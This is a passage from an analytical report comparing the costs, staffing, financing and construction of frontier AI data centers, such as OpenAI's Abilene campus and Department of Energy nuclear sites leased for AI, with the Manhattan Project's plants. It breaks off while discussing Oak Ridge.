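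For four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, they also estimated the cost of experiments and development staff. Hardware made up 47–67% of the total, staff 29–49%, and energy 2–6%.

The split between hardware and people is still roughly right for research and development. Compute was about 64% of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2024, and staff and other costs were 36%. But the cost of developing one model is no longer a good guide to a company's budget, because it leaves out inference and most of the research that did not lead to that model. Energy is also no longer a separate item, because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips and the rent includes electricity.

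### When the laboratory is also the factory

Anthropic uses the same chips for research and production. In the prospectus it describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not explain how it divides the cost. It also says it is constantly short of compute, so it has to choose between running experiments and serving customers.

A company can relieve the shortage by buying short-term compute, but Anthropic says this typically costs more per unit. Anthropic bought about $5 billion of it in the third quarter of 2026, when it made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

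Research and production use the same equipment, so the production share depends mainly on whether research compute counts as production. The table below shows it both ways. The first column counts only final training runs and the cost of serving users as production, and the rest of the compute as research. The second column counts all compute as production. Sales and administration are included in the total but count as neither research nor production. No estimate of final training runs exists for OpenAI in 2025 or for Anthropic, so the first column assumes these runs took 10% of research and development compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024.

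| Company and period | Production share, research compute counted as research | Production share, research compute counted as production |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 25% | 61% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 25% | 53% |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | 21% | 53% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 22% | 57% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | 10% | 62% |

The choice changes OpenAI's production share by 36 percentage points in 2024 and 28 in 2025. The Manhattan Project's share ranged only from 74% to 89% when its accounts were regrouped. OpenAI's share is below that range even on the higher count, partly because the Manhattan Project had no customers to find. Excluding sales and administration costs, OpenAI's production share in 2024 would be between 30% and 73%.

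The Manhattan Project's closest equivalent to research compute was the X-10 pilot reactor. The laboratory that housed it accounted for 1.4% of the project's total spending, while research compute accounted for over a third of OpenAI's.

The lower count better describes the kind of work an AI company does, because researchers decide what to run on those chips and most of the runs are experiments. But the higher count is more useful for working out whom a government would have to hire, because the same chip makers, builders and power companies supply the compute whether it goes to an experiment or to a customer. A government program that sold nothing would still need them. If it had OpenAI's 2024 research and development budget and no other costs, it would spend almost two thirds of its money on compute.

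These budgets also account for construction differently from the bomb project's accounts. The government paid for K-25 as it was built, and the table includes its whole cost. When OpenAI rents a data center, its accounts include only that year's rent, while the owner pays for construction in advance. An AI company's annual spending therefore greatly understates the initial bill for a state that built its own data centers.

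### Copying a model and making plutonium

A trained model is a very large file of numbers. Once a company has paid for the training run, it can copy that file to another data center for little more than the cost of storing and transmitting it. A second plutonium bomb, by contrast, needed as much plutonium as the first.

Inference is the recurring physical expense in AI. Each answer uses chips and electricity, so running twice as many copies of a model at once takes roughly twice the capacity. A government that had a successful AGI model could therefore still need large data centers to get much work out of it. The number would depend on how widely it wanted to use the model, just as the amount of plutonium the Army needed depended on the number of bombs.

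But the cost of using a model can fall much faster than the plants could cut the cost of fissile material. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold while its cost of serving customers grew only about 2.3-fold. More efficient models explain some of the difference. Tom's Hardware points out that a compute shortage also held down serving costs, because Anthropic could not meet all the demand.

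Easy copying makes theft more serious. In 1945 a spy with the complete design of the plutonium bomb would still have needed a plant like Hanford to make the plutonium. Someone who stole a finished model would need enough chips to run it, but could skip the research and the training.

A competitor can also gain a lot without the file. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. They suggest that companies behind the frontier can probably avoid some expensive experiments by learning what worked elsewhere. If so, final training runs should take a larger share of their compute. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to test it reliably.

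A state effort that started behind the leading companies might thus need less research compute than they did, at least until it caught up and could no longer rely on others' results. It would still need computing facilities for training and inference.

### Who uses the world's AI compute

Almost all the fissile material made in the United States during the war came from plants the government built for the bomb. The leading AI companies, by contrast, use only part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX) together used around 20% to 30% of the AI compute operating worldwide at the end of 2025.

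The estimate measures all AI chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100. The three companies probably had fewer than 4 million H100 equivalents. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install. If the delay between sale and use was three months, about 16 million were running. If it was six months, about 12 million were. Much of the range from 20% to 30% comes from this uncertainty.

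Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's AI compute, but they used much of it for cloud customers and for systems that choose advertisements and posts. Epoch AI concluded that the five best-equipped developers, including the AI laboratories inside those two companies, probably used less than half of the total. Its later median estimates for the five add up to 6.1 million H100 equivalents, which is 38% of the total with a three-month delay and 51% with a six-month delay, so "less than half" is likely but not certain.

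Some of the rest probably went to smaller language model developers and to work on images, biology and robotics. A government could in principle redirect part of this capacity to an AGI program without waiting for new construction, an option the Army did not have with enrichment. The government would have to take the capacity from companies that already had uses for it, often from several owners at once.

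That option may shrink. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI considers a simple case in which the top two companies start with 20% of the world's computing power and keep growing at the faster rate. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. Their growth would then depend on how fast the industry could make chips and build data centers, and a state effort would face the same limit.

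### Researchers' pay and scarcity

Experienced AI researchers are scarce, as physicists were in 1944, but the companies compete for them mainly with money. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, offered leading researchers enormous pay packages, according to Epoch AI.

Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The Manhattan Project's contractors employed 68,469 operators and researchers in April 1945, about 13 times as many. Anthropic's number is smaller partly because the people who make the chips and run most of the data centers work for its suppliers.

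The accounts understate what these employees cost. Anthropic recorded $2.2 billion of stock-based pay in the first half of 2026, up from $286 million a year earlier. It had also promised employees shares that would become theirs only if the company went public, and under accounting rules it had not yet recorded any expense for them. If it had gone public on June 30, it would have recorded another $2.9 billion of expense at once, some of it for work in earlier periods. That would raise stock-based pay from 13% to about 26% of the half-year's spending and cut compute's share from 53% to 45%.

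Employees' options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, were worth far more than that. Holders could buy shares for an average of $2.89 each, and their total gain on paper at the end of June was $98.2 billion, six times what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025 and the first half of 2026 combined. Most of that gain came from the rise in the company's value after it granted the options, so it doesn't measure what Anthropic meant to pay. Nor can a typical researcher's gain be worked out from the total, because people who joined early probably hold much of it and the company does not publish individual holdings. But the gains affect what another employer would have to offer someone who would lose options by leaving.

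OpenAI's staff costs are harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent $1 billion on staff between August and December 2025, compared with $4 billion on inference. The staff figure comes from a calculation of what it cost to run the company's models in those months, and it may not include everyone who worked on new models.

A government laboratory has no shares to offer and would struggle to match these incomes with salaries. Some researchers would probably accept less for work they thought important, as scientists at Los Alamos accepted isolation. The Manhattan Project mostly avoided the problem by leaving people on its contractors' payrolls and reimbursing the contractors. A state AGI effort could do the same with the AI companies, but the government would then have to decide whether to reimburse their staff's stock compensation.

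## Abilene: who builds and pays for a large AI data center

OpenAI rents most of its compute, so other companies have to finance its data centers. Its flagship site is a campus of eight buildings in Abilene, Texas. President Trump announced the project in January 2025 as part of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, the cloud provider Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank to spend $500 billion on AI data centers. The companies and their lenders were to provide the money. TBPN Digest (2025), which summarizes a Bloomberg report, lists initial pledges of $19 billion each from OpenAI and SoftBank, and $7 billion each from Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX.

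### What each party owns and risks

DuPont designed, built and ran the whole plant at Hanford, but at Abilene several companies divide the work. Crusoe, which used to mine cryptocurrency, develops the site. Oracle leases the buildings, fills them with Nvidia's chips and sells the computing to OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Oracle’s Deluge of AI Debt Pushes Wall Street to the Limit*, a reprint of a spring 2026 Wall Street Journal report, describes Oracle as the tenant and OpenAI as the subtenant. Crusoe's project borrowed about $10 billion, which does not appear on Oracle's balance sheet.

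| Party | Part in the project | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Crusoe | Develops the buildings and an on-site gas power plant | Its investment, if the tenant stops paying rent |
| Banks and other lenders | Lent about $10 billion for construction | Loans that Crusoe cannot repay |
| Oracle | Leases the buildings and owns the chips | Rent it still owes and chips with no user, if OpenAI leaves |
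| OpenAI | Uses the compute | Capacity it needs, if the site is late, or payments it has promised, if its revenue falls short |
| Nvidia | Designs and sells the chips | Future sales |
| TSMC | Manufactures Nvidia's chips | Future orders |
| Power companies | Supply electricity through the Texas grid | Revenue from a very large customer |

Oracle may be the most exposed because its commitments could last much longer than OpenAI's. Infobae's *Oracle asegura que tiene fondos para cumplir su contrato* (2026) puts OpenAI's main contract with Oracle, which covers several sites, at $300 billion over five years. A less reliable source, gentic.news' *Stargate Abilene*, puts Oracle's lease at 15 years. If that is right, and OpenAI has committed to Abilene for only five, Oracle could owe ten more years of rent without an assured customer. It would also have to replace the chips at least once in that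 time.

### From cleared land to working chips

The developers first planned to mine cryptocurrency at the site, which had a 200-megawatt substation dating from 2022. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) reconstructs the site's later development from satellite images, permits and company statements.

| Date | Stage | Computing equipment in operation (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Land clearing begins | 0 |
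| June 2025 | First Nvidia racks arrive | 0 |
| September 2025 | Building 1 starts operating | 103 |
| December 2025 | Building 2 | 206 |
| May 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 | 412 |
| September 2026 | Buildings 5 and 6 | 618 |
| November 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 (estimated) | 824 |

The last column counts only the power for computing equipment. Cooling and other needs bring the planned total to about 1.2 gigawatts, more than four times Oak Ridge's peak demand in 1945.

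Oracle has confirmed only part of this, telling investors on September 10 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings. Epoch AI estimated the date for the last two from how long an earlier building took to begin operating after reaching a similar stage. Infobae reports that Oracle said on November 20 that construction was nearly finished, so Epoch AI's date may be slightly early. At least three quarters of the campus was therefore in use by late 2026, and Oracle says OpenAI trained its Astra model there.

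The campus is a few months behind one earlier schedule. In March 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* said all eight buildings would be finished by the middle of the year. WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026), an Associated Press story from the same month, said the end of the year.

About 3,000 people were working on the site in July 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* (2025) reports that Crusoe thanked 7,000 electricians and other tradespeople that November, a number that may include people who had already left. Even 7,000 is less than a sixth of Hanford's peak construction workforce. One reason is that DuPont also had to build a camp and a town at Hanford. Another is that most of the money at Abilene goes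 to equipment made elsewhere.

Construction has not been much faster than it was during the war. Building 1 took 16 months from land clearing to operation, about as long as K-25. The full campus will have taken at least 30 months, compared with 25 for Hanford. Abilene's builders had far less to invent, but they had no wartime powers over labor and materials.

### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated that a typical AI data center costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, the power available to the computing equipment alone. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of that and everything else for $14 billion. The cost is closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, which includes cooling and other overheads. Estimates of cost per gigawatt can therefore differ by almost half depending on which measure of power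 they use.

*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an article on research by the brokerage firm Bernstein, breaks down the cost of power and cooling equipment in more detail. The table below applies Bernstein's percentages for those two categories to Epoch AI's total.

| Part | $ billion per gigawatt of server power | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | 30.0 | 68% |
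| Generators, turbines, transformers and backup power units | 6.6 | 15% |
| Cooling | 1.8 | 4% |
| Buildings, land, labor and other equipment | 5.6 | 13% |
| Total | 44.0 | 100% |

The dollar figures for power and cooling may be somewhat high, because Bernstein's own total appears to be only a little over $30 billion. Newer chips could raise costs. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports an estimate from the server maker Foxconn for sites with Nvidia's latest chips.

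Epoch AI estimates Abilene's cost at $31.2 billion, or about $38 billion per gigawatt of server power. It gives the same rate for two nearby projects, in *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026) and *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026). The three estimates probably share one cost assumption, so they do not confirm one another.

If 32% of Abilene's cost was for things other than computing hardware, as in the table, that part came to about $10 billion, which is about what Crusoe's project borrowed. This is consistent with Crusoe's lenders paying for the buildings and power equipment and Oracle paying for the chips, although Crusoe and its investors probably also put in some of their own money.

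Electricity is a small part of the annual cost. Epoch AI also modeled a typical site with one gigawatt of computing equipment, and its assumptions imply an electricity bill of about $590 million a year. The full annual cost, including depreciation of the chips and buildings and the cost of capital, is about $8.5 billion. Doubling the price of electricity would raise that total by about 7%. Leaving a finished site without power would waste roughly $20 million a day, which helps explain why developers pay extra for their own gas plants when the grid can't connect them soon enough.

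### Why electricity is usually the bottleneck

The large American sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025 take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt, based partly on the companies' own projections. The steps overlap, so the total time is shorter than the sum of their durations. Epoch AI assumes about 150 days from finishing a building's roof to starting operation, including the interior work, the server racks and the network. It thinks three months was enough to install about 50,000 of Nvidia's chip units in Abilene's first building.

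The power supply at Abilene took longer. By September 2025 five gas turbines were in place and five more were under construction, and the gas plant looked complete in March 2026. The main one-gigawatt substation was unfinished in September 2025 and looked nearly complete in January 2026.

That was about four months before buildings 3 and 4 started operating, so interior work probably determined the pace at that stage. Unlike a site that starts with no power connection, Abilene also had the old substation, which Epoch AI considers enough for the first two buildings.

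Accounts of the gas plant's purpose differ. TBPN Digest says Crusoe built it because local utilities could not meet the demand, while Oracle has called it a backup to the grid. The plant can generate about 350 megawatts, less than a third of what the full campus needs, so it cannot be the main source once all eight buildings are running. It may well have mattered more early on. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* describes the arrangement as a hybrid of grid power and on-site gas.

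Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found that at least three of the seven American Stargate sites would use on-site gas to avoid the long wait for a grid connection. But a gas plant needs fuel and permits. The operator of a gas pipeline for the New Mexico site, Project Jupiter, has delayed the pipeline's expected opening to February 2027. The campus also still needed an air permit in late 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Data Center Delays Raise New Questions For ORCL, BE And APLD*. The article quotes the investment firm IO Fund, which said "the new bottleneck is permission." Wartime powers like those behind Hanford would have helped the New Mexico site more than additional money.

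### Ownership, other uses and loss of value

The wartime plants and Abilene differ on four points that affect whether private investors would pay for them.

| | Oak Ridge and Hanford | Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the plant | The government | Crusoe and its investors (buildings), Oracle (chips) |
| Who bears the loss if it fails | The government | Crusoe, its lenders or Oracle, depending on what goes wrong |
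| Other use | Almost none, apart from the borrowed silver and K-25's power plant | Other tenants and many kinds of computing |
| How fast it loses value | S-50 and most of Y-12 closed within two years of the war, while K-25 ran until 1964 | Chips within years, buildings and power equipment more slowly |

OpenAI, Oracle and Crusoe had discussed expanding the Abilene campus to about 2 gigawatts, but OpenAI dropped the idea in March 2026. OpenAI said only that it preferred to put the capacity elsewhere. The Wall Street Journal reported that lenders did not want to finance the expansion with Oracle as the tenant. Tom's Hardware cites another report that power was about a year away, by which time Nvidia would be selling better chips. These explanations are compatible, since a delay makes it harder to justify buying today's chips and to borrow for them.

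Crusoe found a replacement before the month ended in Microsoft, which agreed to take two new buildings and a 900-megawatt power plant next to OpenAI's campus. Nvidia had wanted the site to use its chips rather than AMD's, and reportedly gave Crusoe a $150 million deposit and helped it court Meta, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled*.

This case was easier than re-letting a finished data center would be, because Crusoe had not yet built the space and Microsoft could choose its own equipment. Demand for compute was also strong, but Crusoe still paused a project in Wyoming after failing to win customers including Google (Collins, 2026, *Crusoe said it had “paused” a plan*). Other tenants would also be scarcer in the situation lenders worry about most, because if OpenAI failed because people wanted less AI than expected, other AI companies would probably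 be cutting back too.

The chips also lose value quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene has the computing power of about 1.02 million Nvidia H100 chips for $31.2 billion. It expects the Shackelford site, about 20 kilometers away, to have the equivalent of 3.62 million for $53.0 billion when it is finished around the end of 2028. Each dollar there should buy about twice as much compute because the chips will be newer. On that basis, Abilene's computing equipment would lose roughly half of its replacement value in two years. Its rental income could fall more slowly if compute remained scarce, since customers who can't get the newest chips may still pay for older ones.

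In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt site costs about $13 billion a year if its computing equipment lasts three years and about $7 billion if it lasts seven. To keep such a site up to date, a government that owned it would have to replace the equipment that made up about two thirds of its original investment every few years, though it could keep using the buildings and power supply much longer.

### Oracle's credit and the Stargate loans

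By late 2025 Stargate's lenders were running into their own limits. Banks that make large construction loans usually plan to sell shares of them to other lenders. JPMorgan and other banks had arranged $38 billion for two more sites that the developer Vantage was building for Oracle, in Shackelford County, Texas, and in Wisconsin. According to the Wall Street Journal, the banks struggled for months to sell shares of that debt because potential buyers had rules against lending too much against a single tenant. Futurism's *Trump's Huge AI Project Is Running Into a Major Financial Problem* (2026) recounts that Business Insider had reported similar difficulties in January.

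Vantage told the Journal that the loans had attracted more than 50 lenders and that the banks had placed them successfully. In May the *Financial Times* reported that banks were still looking for ways to pass on the risk. The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks* describes one method, in which a bank keeps a loan but pays a fund or insurer to absorb some of the loss if the borrower defaults.

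In July the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating from BBB to BBB-, one step above speculative, or "junk", debt. OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's $638 billion in contracted future business, according to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*. S&P warned that if OpenAI collapsed, Oracle would have enormous capacity it could not fill. By contrast, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, often called hyperscalers because they own very large data centers and use or rent out the compute, could use spare capacity for their own work.

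The worst trouble has been in New Mexico. In September CNA's *Oracle's $18 billion data center debt under pressure, FT reports* reported that banks were quoting the site's $18 billion in loans at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. Less than a week later Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, which invokes a clause excusing a party from its obligations because of events outside its control. Wheatley (2026), in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*, attributes the notice to energy delays. Oracle said the notice did not in itself mean the project was late, but it could let Oracle delay payments, leaving the developer and its lenders waiting for their money.

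HSBC then sold about $300 million of the loan at a price in the mid-80s, according to The Straits Times' *HSBC offloads US$300m in troubled data centre loan at steep discount*, a Bloomberg report. At 85 cents on the dollar, HSBC would have lost about $45 million, before counting any fees it had earned. In November, ING offered about $500 million of data center loans for sale at once. The Standard's *ING puts $500 million of data-center loans up for sale* links that sale to a wider fall in technology shares after the midterm elections, when investors feared tougher regulation of AI. ING's sale is weaker evidence of trouble at Stargate than HSBC's, because only $25 million of the loans came from the New Mexico site. Ehsan (2026), in *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million*, notes that nobody has called any of the loans impaired.

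Oracle can still raise money, but at a high cost. In the quarter it reported in September, it spent $28.5 billion on capital expenditure (long-lived assets such as buildings and chips), and its total cash spending exceeded the cash it brought in by $5.4 billion. On November 3, two days before the sharpest fall in the markets, it arranged to sell $20 billion of new shares and bonds. The bonds pay between 7.0% and 8.65% interest, according to *Oracle Aktie*, an article on a German investment website.

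EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026) reports that Oracle said on November 20 it now had all the funding it needed for the OpenAI contract. This is Oracle's own claim, and its plan relies partly on financing from suppliers. The claim also does not show whether OpenAI will be able to pay its bills.

### When state money would be needed

The strains of 2026 do not show that large AI data centers need government money. Private investors have paid for most of Abilene, and investment in AI data centers and equipment reached 1.4% of US economic output in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Most US states exempt data center equipment from sales tax, but that is far from paying for construction. Lenders have mainly worried about how much of the debt depends on Oracle and OpenAI, and The Wall Street Journal found them still willing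 to lend freely to Google, Microsoft and Meta.

The case for state money would be stronger if lenders pulled back from the whole industry. Morgan Stanley's analysts expect the big technology companies to spend $3 trillion on AI through 2028 and to fund only about half of that from their own business. The rest depends on investors, and the market fall in November showed how quickly they can change their minds. Hoffman (2026), in *AI’s financial Jenga towers start to wobble*, describes the loans, insurance policies and staged payments behind these projects as so interconnected that one failure can cause losses for several parties.

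Even then, a government might not have to build anything itself. It could sign a long lease, and banks would lend against its promise to pay rent instead of Oracle's. That should lower the interest rate, and each percentage point less would save about $310 million a year on the full cost of Abilene. But the government would have to keep paying rent even if it no longer needed the compute, so it would bear that risk, much as the US government bore nearly all the risk in 1942.

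Private financing would be hardest to find for a data center that a government wanted to keep secret or reserve for its own use. If the government left, lenders could not count on finding another tenant, and the chips would keep losing value while the site sat empty. The government would probably have to pay for such a site itself or guarantee the debt.

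## Federal nuclear sites leased for AI data centers

Since 2025 the US government has offered private companies land for AI data centers at sites where it once made material for nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy owns these sites, along with the laboratories that grew out of the Manhattan Project. Companies that accept must pay for what they build.

### From 16 candidate sites to three projects

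In April 2025 the Department of Energy named 16 federal sites that might suit AI data centers and the power plants to run them. That July it chose the first four: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation, the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, and Paducah in Kentucky. The trade magazine POWER traces the choice to executive orders in which President Trump told agencies to use federal land to speed up construction.

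The department did not follow that list closely. Its first project, announced in March 2026, was at Portsmouth in southern Ohio, which was one of the 16 sites but not one of the four. It chose developers for Savannah River and Paducah in July 2026, and by late August it was turning down proposals for Oak Ridge.

| Site | Developer | Planned data center | Planned power supply | Status in August 2026 |
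|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | SB Energy, majority-owned by SoftBank | 10 gigawatts | Up to 10 gigawatts, mostly gas | OpenAI had leased the data center, but the federal land lease was unfinished |
| Paducah | Brookfield (data center), NextEra Energy (power) | 1.8 gigawatts | Up to 2 gigawatts of gas, plus batteries | Developers chosen, final contracts unsigned |
| Savannah River | Amentum | 1 gigawatt | About 2 gigawatts, first gas and later nuclear | Developer chosen to negotiate a lease |
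| Oak Ridge | None | None | None | Proposals turned down for now |

Portsmouth and Paducah are former gaseous diffusion plants, which enriched uranium by the method pioneered at K-25. Paducah ran from 1952 to 2013. DuPont returned to weapons work at Savannah River in 1950, and the site still handles nuclear materials and waste.

The Savannah River project is the least settled of the three. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, asked for proposals in September 2025 and picked Amentum, an engineering contractor. The selection only allows Amentum to negotiate, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology. A lease would still need permits, safety and security reviews, and other federal approvals. The plan also depends on a later switch from gas power to advanced nuclear reactors, according to World Nuclear News'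 *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026).

### Paducah: who builds and who pays

The Department of Energy asked for offers on the Paducah site in November 2025 and announced its choice on July 29, 2026. Brookfield, a New York investment firm, is to lease the land and develop and operate the data center. NextEra, a large electric utility, is to build and own the power plant. Two member-owned local utilities would handle wholesale and retail electricity sales. More than $100 billion of private money is to pay for the project, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026).

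Brookfield would lease about 600 acres, a company spokesperson told the local radio station WKMS (*$100B data center, gas-fired power plant to be developed around Paducah*, 2026). That is about a sixth of the site. Investing News Network (*Historic $100B AI Hub Rises on Kentucky Nuclear Site*, 2026) gives a figure of more than 3,500 acres, which appears to be the area of the whole site.

The July announcements don't break down the $100 billion. If the split matched Epoch AI's estimate for a typical AI data center, about $68 billion would go to makers of chips and servers, and about $32 billion to builders and power suppliers.

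The total is hard to reconcile with other estimates. The partners expect to get just over 1.2 gigawatts of computing capacity from the 1.8 gigawatts supplied to the campus. Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power would put the cost of that capacity at about $53 billion. Newer chips and a dedicated power plant would raise the figure, but it is unclear whether they could nearly double it.

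The $100 billion figure may also be less firm than the announcements suggest. In the partners' joint statement, Paducah American Energy Hub's *DOE Site in Western Kentucky Revitalized with Data Center Campus* (2026), Brookfield chief executive Bruce Flatt calls the site "the seed of our plan to invest $100 billion in AI infrastructure". His words could describe a program covering several sites, although the same statement also applies the figure to Paducah alone. Until the partners publish a budget, it is safer to treat the figure as a statement of intent.

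The partners promise up to 4.6 gigawatts of "dedicated generation resources", but 2.6 gigawatts of that is batteries, which store electricity and do not generate it. The gas plant would produce at most 2 gigawatts, and the campus could use 1.8. The department says the project will send surplus electricity to the regional grid and help lower bills, but with the campus at full load, that surplus would be at most about 0.2 gigawatts.

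The partners expect about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones. K-25 employed about 20 times as many people as the finished campus would. A government that took over such a campus would therefore have little trouble finding operators. It would depend much more on the companies that make the equipment, and would need them again each time the chips wore out or became outdated.

The department expects construction at Paducah to finish in 2031, while the partners say 2032, and neither explains the difference. Even 2031 is about five years after the selection, compared with 25 months for Hanford, though WKMS reports that the first parts of the campus could open as early as 2028.

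Much of this was still provisional when the department announced it. The partners had not yet signed the final contracts, and their statement described the project as "subject to negotiation and execution of definitive documentation". Nearly a month later, the department was still working on the lease. The Kentucky Public Service Commission, which regulates the local utilities, also has to approve the agreement to supply power.

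The announcements name no customer for the compute either, which matters to lenders. Brookfield has more money of its own than Crusoe had at Abilene, so it may be able to start without a tenant. But few investors would want to buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips for a campus before finding someone to use them.

### What the government contributes

The department's terms for Paducah leave almost all the cost and work to the developer. The department asked for proposals "solely funded by the applicants". According to POWER, the successful applicant has to build, operate and eventually decommission the project, and arrange its own connection to the grid.

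The government contributes the land and the infrastructure already on it. The Paducah site has high-capacity transmission lines, a water treatment plant, fiber-optic cables and roads, all left over from enriching uranium. The partners say this will significantly speed up the project. They have an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, since an old substation gave Abilene a similar head start. The existing lines will not be enough, however, and NextEra plans to upgrade them as well as build the gas plant.

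The government also remains responsible for cleaning up the old plant. The department has projected that this will take until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026), an Associated Press story. The government would have to pay for the cleanup with or without a data center, so the $17 billion is not a subsidy to Brookfield. The developer may pay some of the cleanup cost at Portsmouth, where SB Energy has committed to fund a faster cleanup, according to ServerNews' *SoftBank построит 10-ГВт ИИ ЦОД и газовую электростанцию*, a Russian summary of a report in The Register.

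For the Paducah lease, the department relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and the Hall Amendment of 1993. The amendment lets it lease property it does not need at facilities it is closing or reorganizing, so a data center for the government's own AI work would presumably need a different legal basis. It would also need money from Congress.

Owning the land also does not give the government control of the electricity. At Paducah, the department has nothing like the powers the Army had during the war. A state commission has authority over how the utilities divide their costs and set their rates, and it could delay the project or change its terms.

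The administration has used persuasion where it lacks such powers. In March 2026 it got Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI to sign the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary promise to provide or buy the generating capacity their data centers need and to pay for grid upgrades. More than 200 organizations, including NextEra, had joined by late July. The pledge keeps some costs off other customers' bills and means that the companies, not the government, pay for the new power plants.

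### Portsmouth: foreign money and a private guarantee

Portsmouth is the largest of the projects. The department announced plans for a 10-gigawatt data center and about as much new generating capacity, including 9.2 gigawatts from gas, according to AP's *Trump officials announce 10-gigawatt data center, gas plants for former Ohio uranium* (2026). SB Energy is also putting $4.2 billion into the regional grid.

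The government helped find the money for this site as well as the land. Japan is to provide $33.3 billion for the gas plant under a trade agreement that commits it to invest $550 billion in the United States, according to Reuters' *Japan’s SoftBank and AEP strike public-private deal for Ohio natural gas power* (2026). The money would probably not have gone to this site without federal trade negotiations, though it does not come from the US budget.

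SoftBank has set up a consortium to build and finance the gas plant. Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky* lists 21 possible members. Seven are banks, and most of the others, such as Hitachi, GE Vernova, Bechtel and Kiewit, make electrical equipment or build large plants. Apart from the banks, they are much the same kinds of company the Army hired for Oak Ridge.

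On August 17 OpenAI announced that it would rent the data center for 20 years. SB Energy will build, own and operate it on a mixture of private and federal land, according to Plant Services' *Nvidia secures AI compute capacity at data center campus in Ohio*. This arrangement is closer to DuPont's at Hanford than Abilene's is, because one company will both build and operate the site. But SB Energy will also own the data center, whereas the government owned Hanford.

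The first phase would have 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, and Nvidia has an option to add another 3.75. OpenAI estimates that building the campus will take six years and employ 35,000 people temporarily, and that running it will create 2,500 permanent jobs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI to lease massive new AI data centre in US* (2026). Having 35,000 people on the site at once would come close to Hanford's peak construction workforce, but the figure probably counts everyone hired over the six years.

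Lenders wanted more security than OpenAI's 20-year lease, so Nvidia agreed to guarantee part of the data center's value. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, SB Energy would first look for another tenant at the same rent if OpenAI left. If it found none, it would try to sell the site, and Nvidia would make up any shortfall in value, up to $105 billion once the first phase is complete. The guarantee does not cover buildings still under construction.

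In return, Nvidia becomes the only chip supplier for the first phase and gets a stake in SB Energy. Nvidia has a strong reason to take the risk because it expects to sell hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips there. In 1942 no company had a comparable reason to insure Hanford, because the government was the only customer for plutonium.

Nvidia considered guaranteeing the full campus for about $250 billion, but its shares fell 5% when the Journal reported the talks, and it then offered a smaller guarantee. A larger project, or one that offered the guarantor no chip sales, might not find a private guarantor.

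Unusually, OpenAI signed its lease with SB Energy at Portsmouth before the department had completed its own lease of the federal land, which was still unfinished nine days later. This may cause little trouble if the first buildings go up on the private part of the campus. The timing suggests that the companies considered the government's agreement safe enough to base a very large deal on, perhaps because the Commerce and Energy Secretaries had both been closely involved.

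### Why Oak Ridge dropped out

In October 2025 the Department of Energy offered two pieces of land at Oak Ridge, 95 acres near Oak Ridge National Laboratory and 150 acres at an industrial park. The second included 83 acres of the former K-25 site that now belong to the Manhattan Project National Historical Park. An official called the plan part of "Manhattan Project 2.0".

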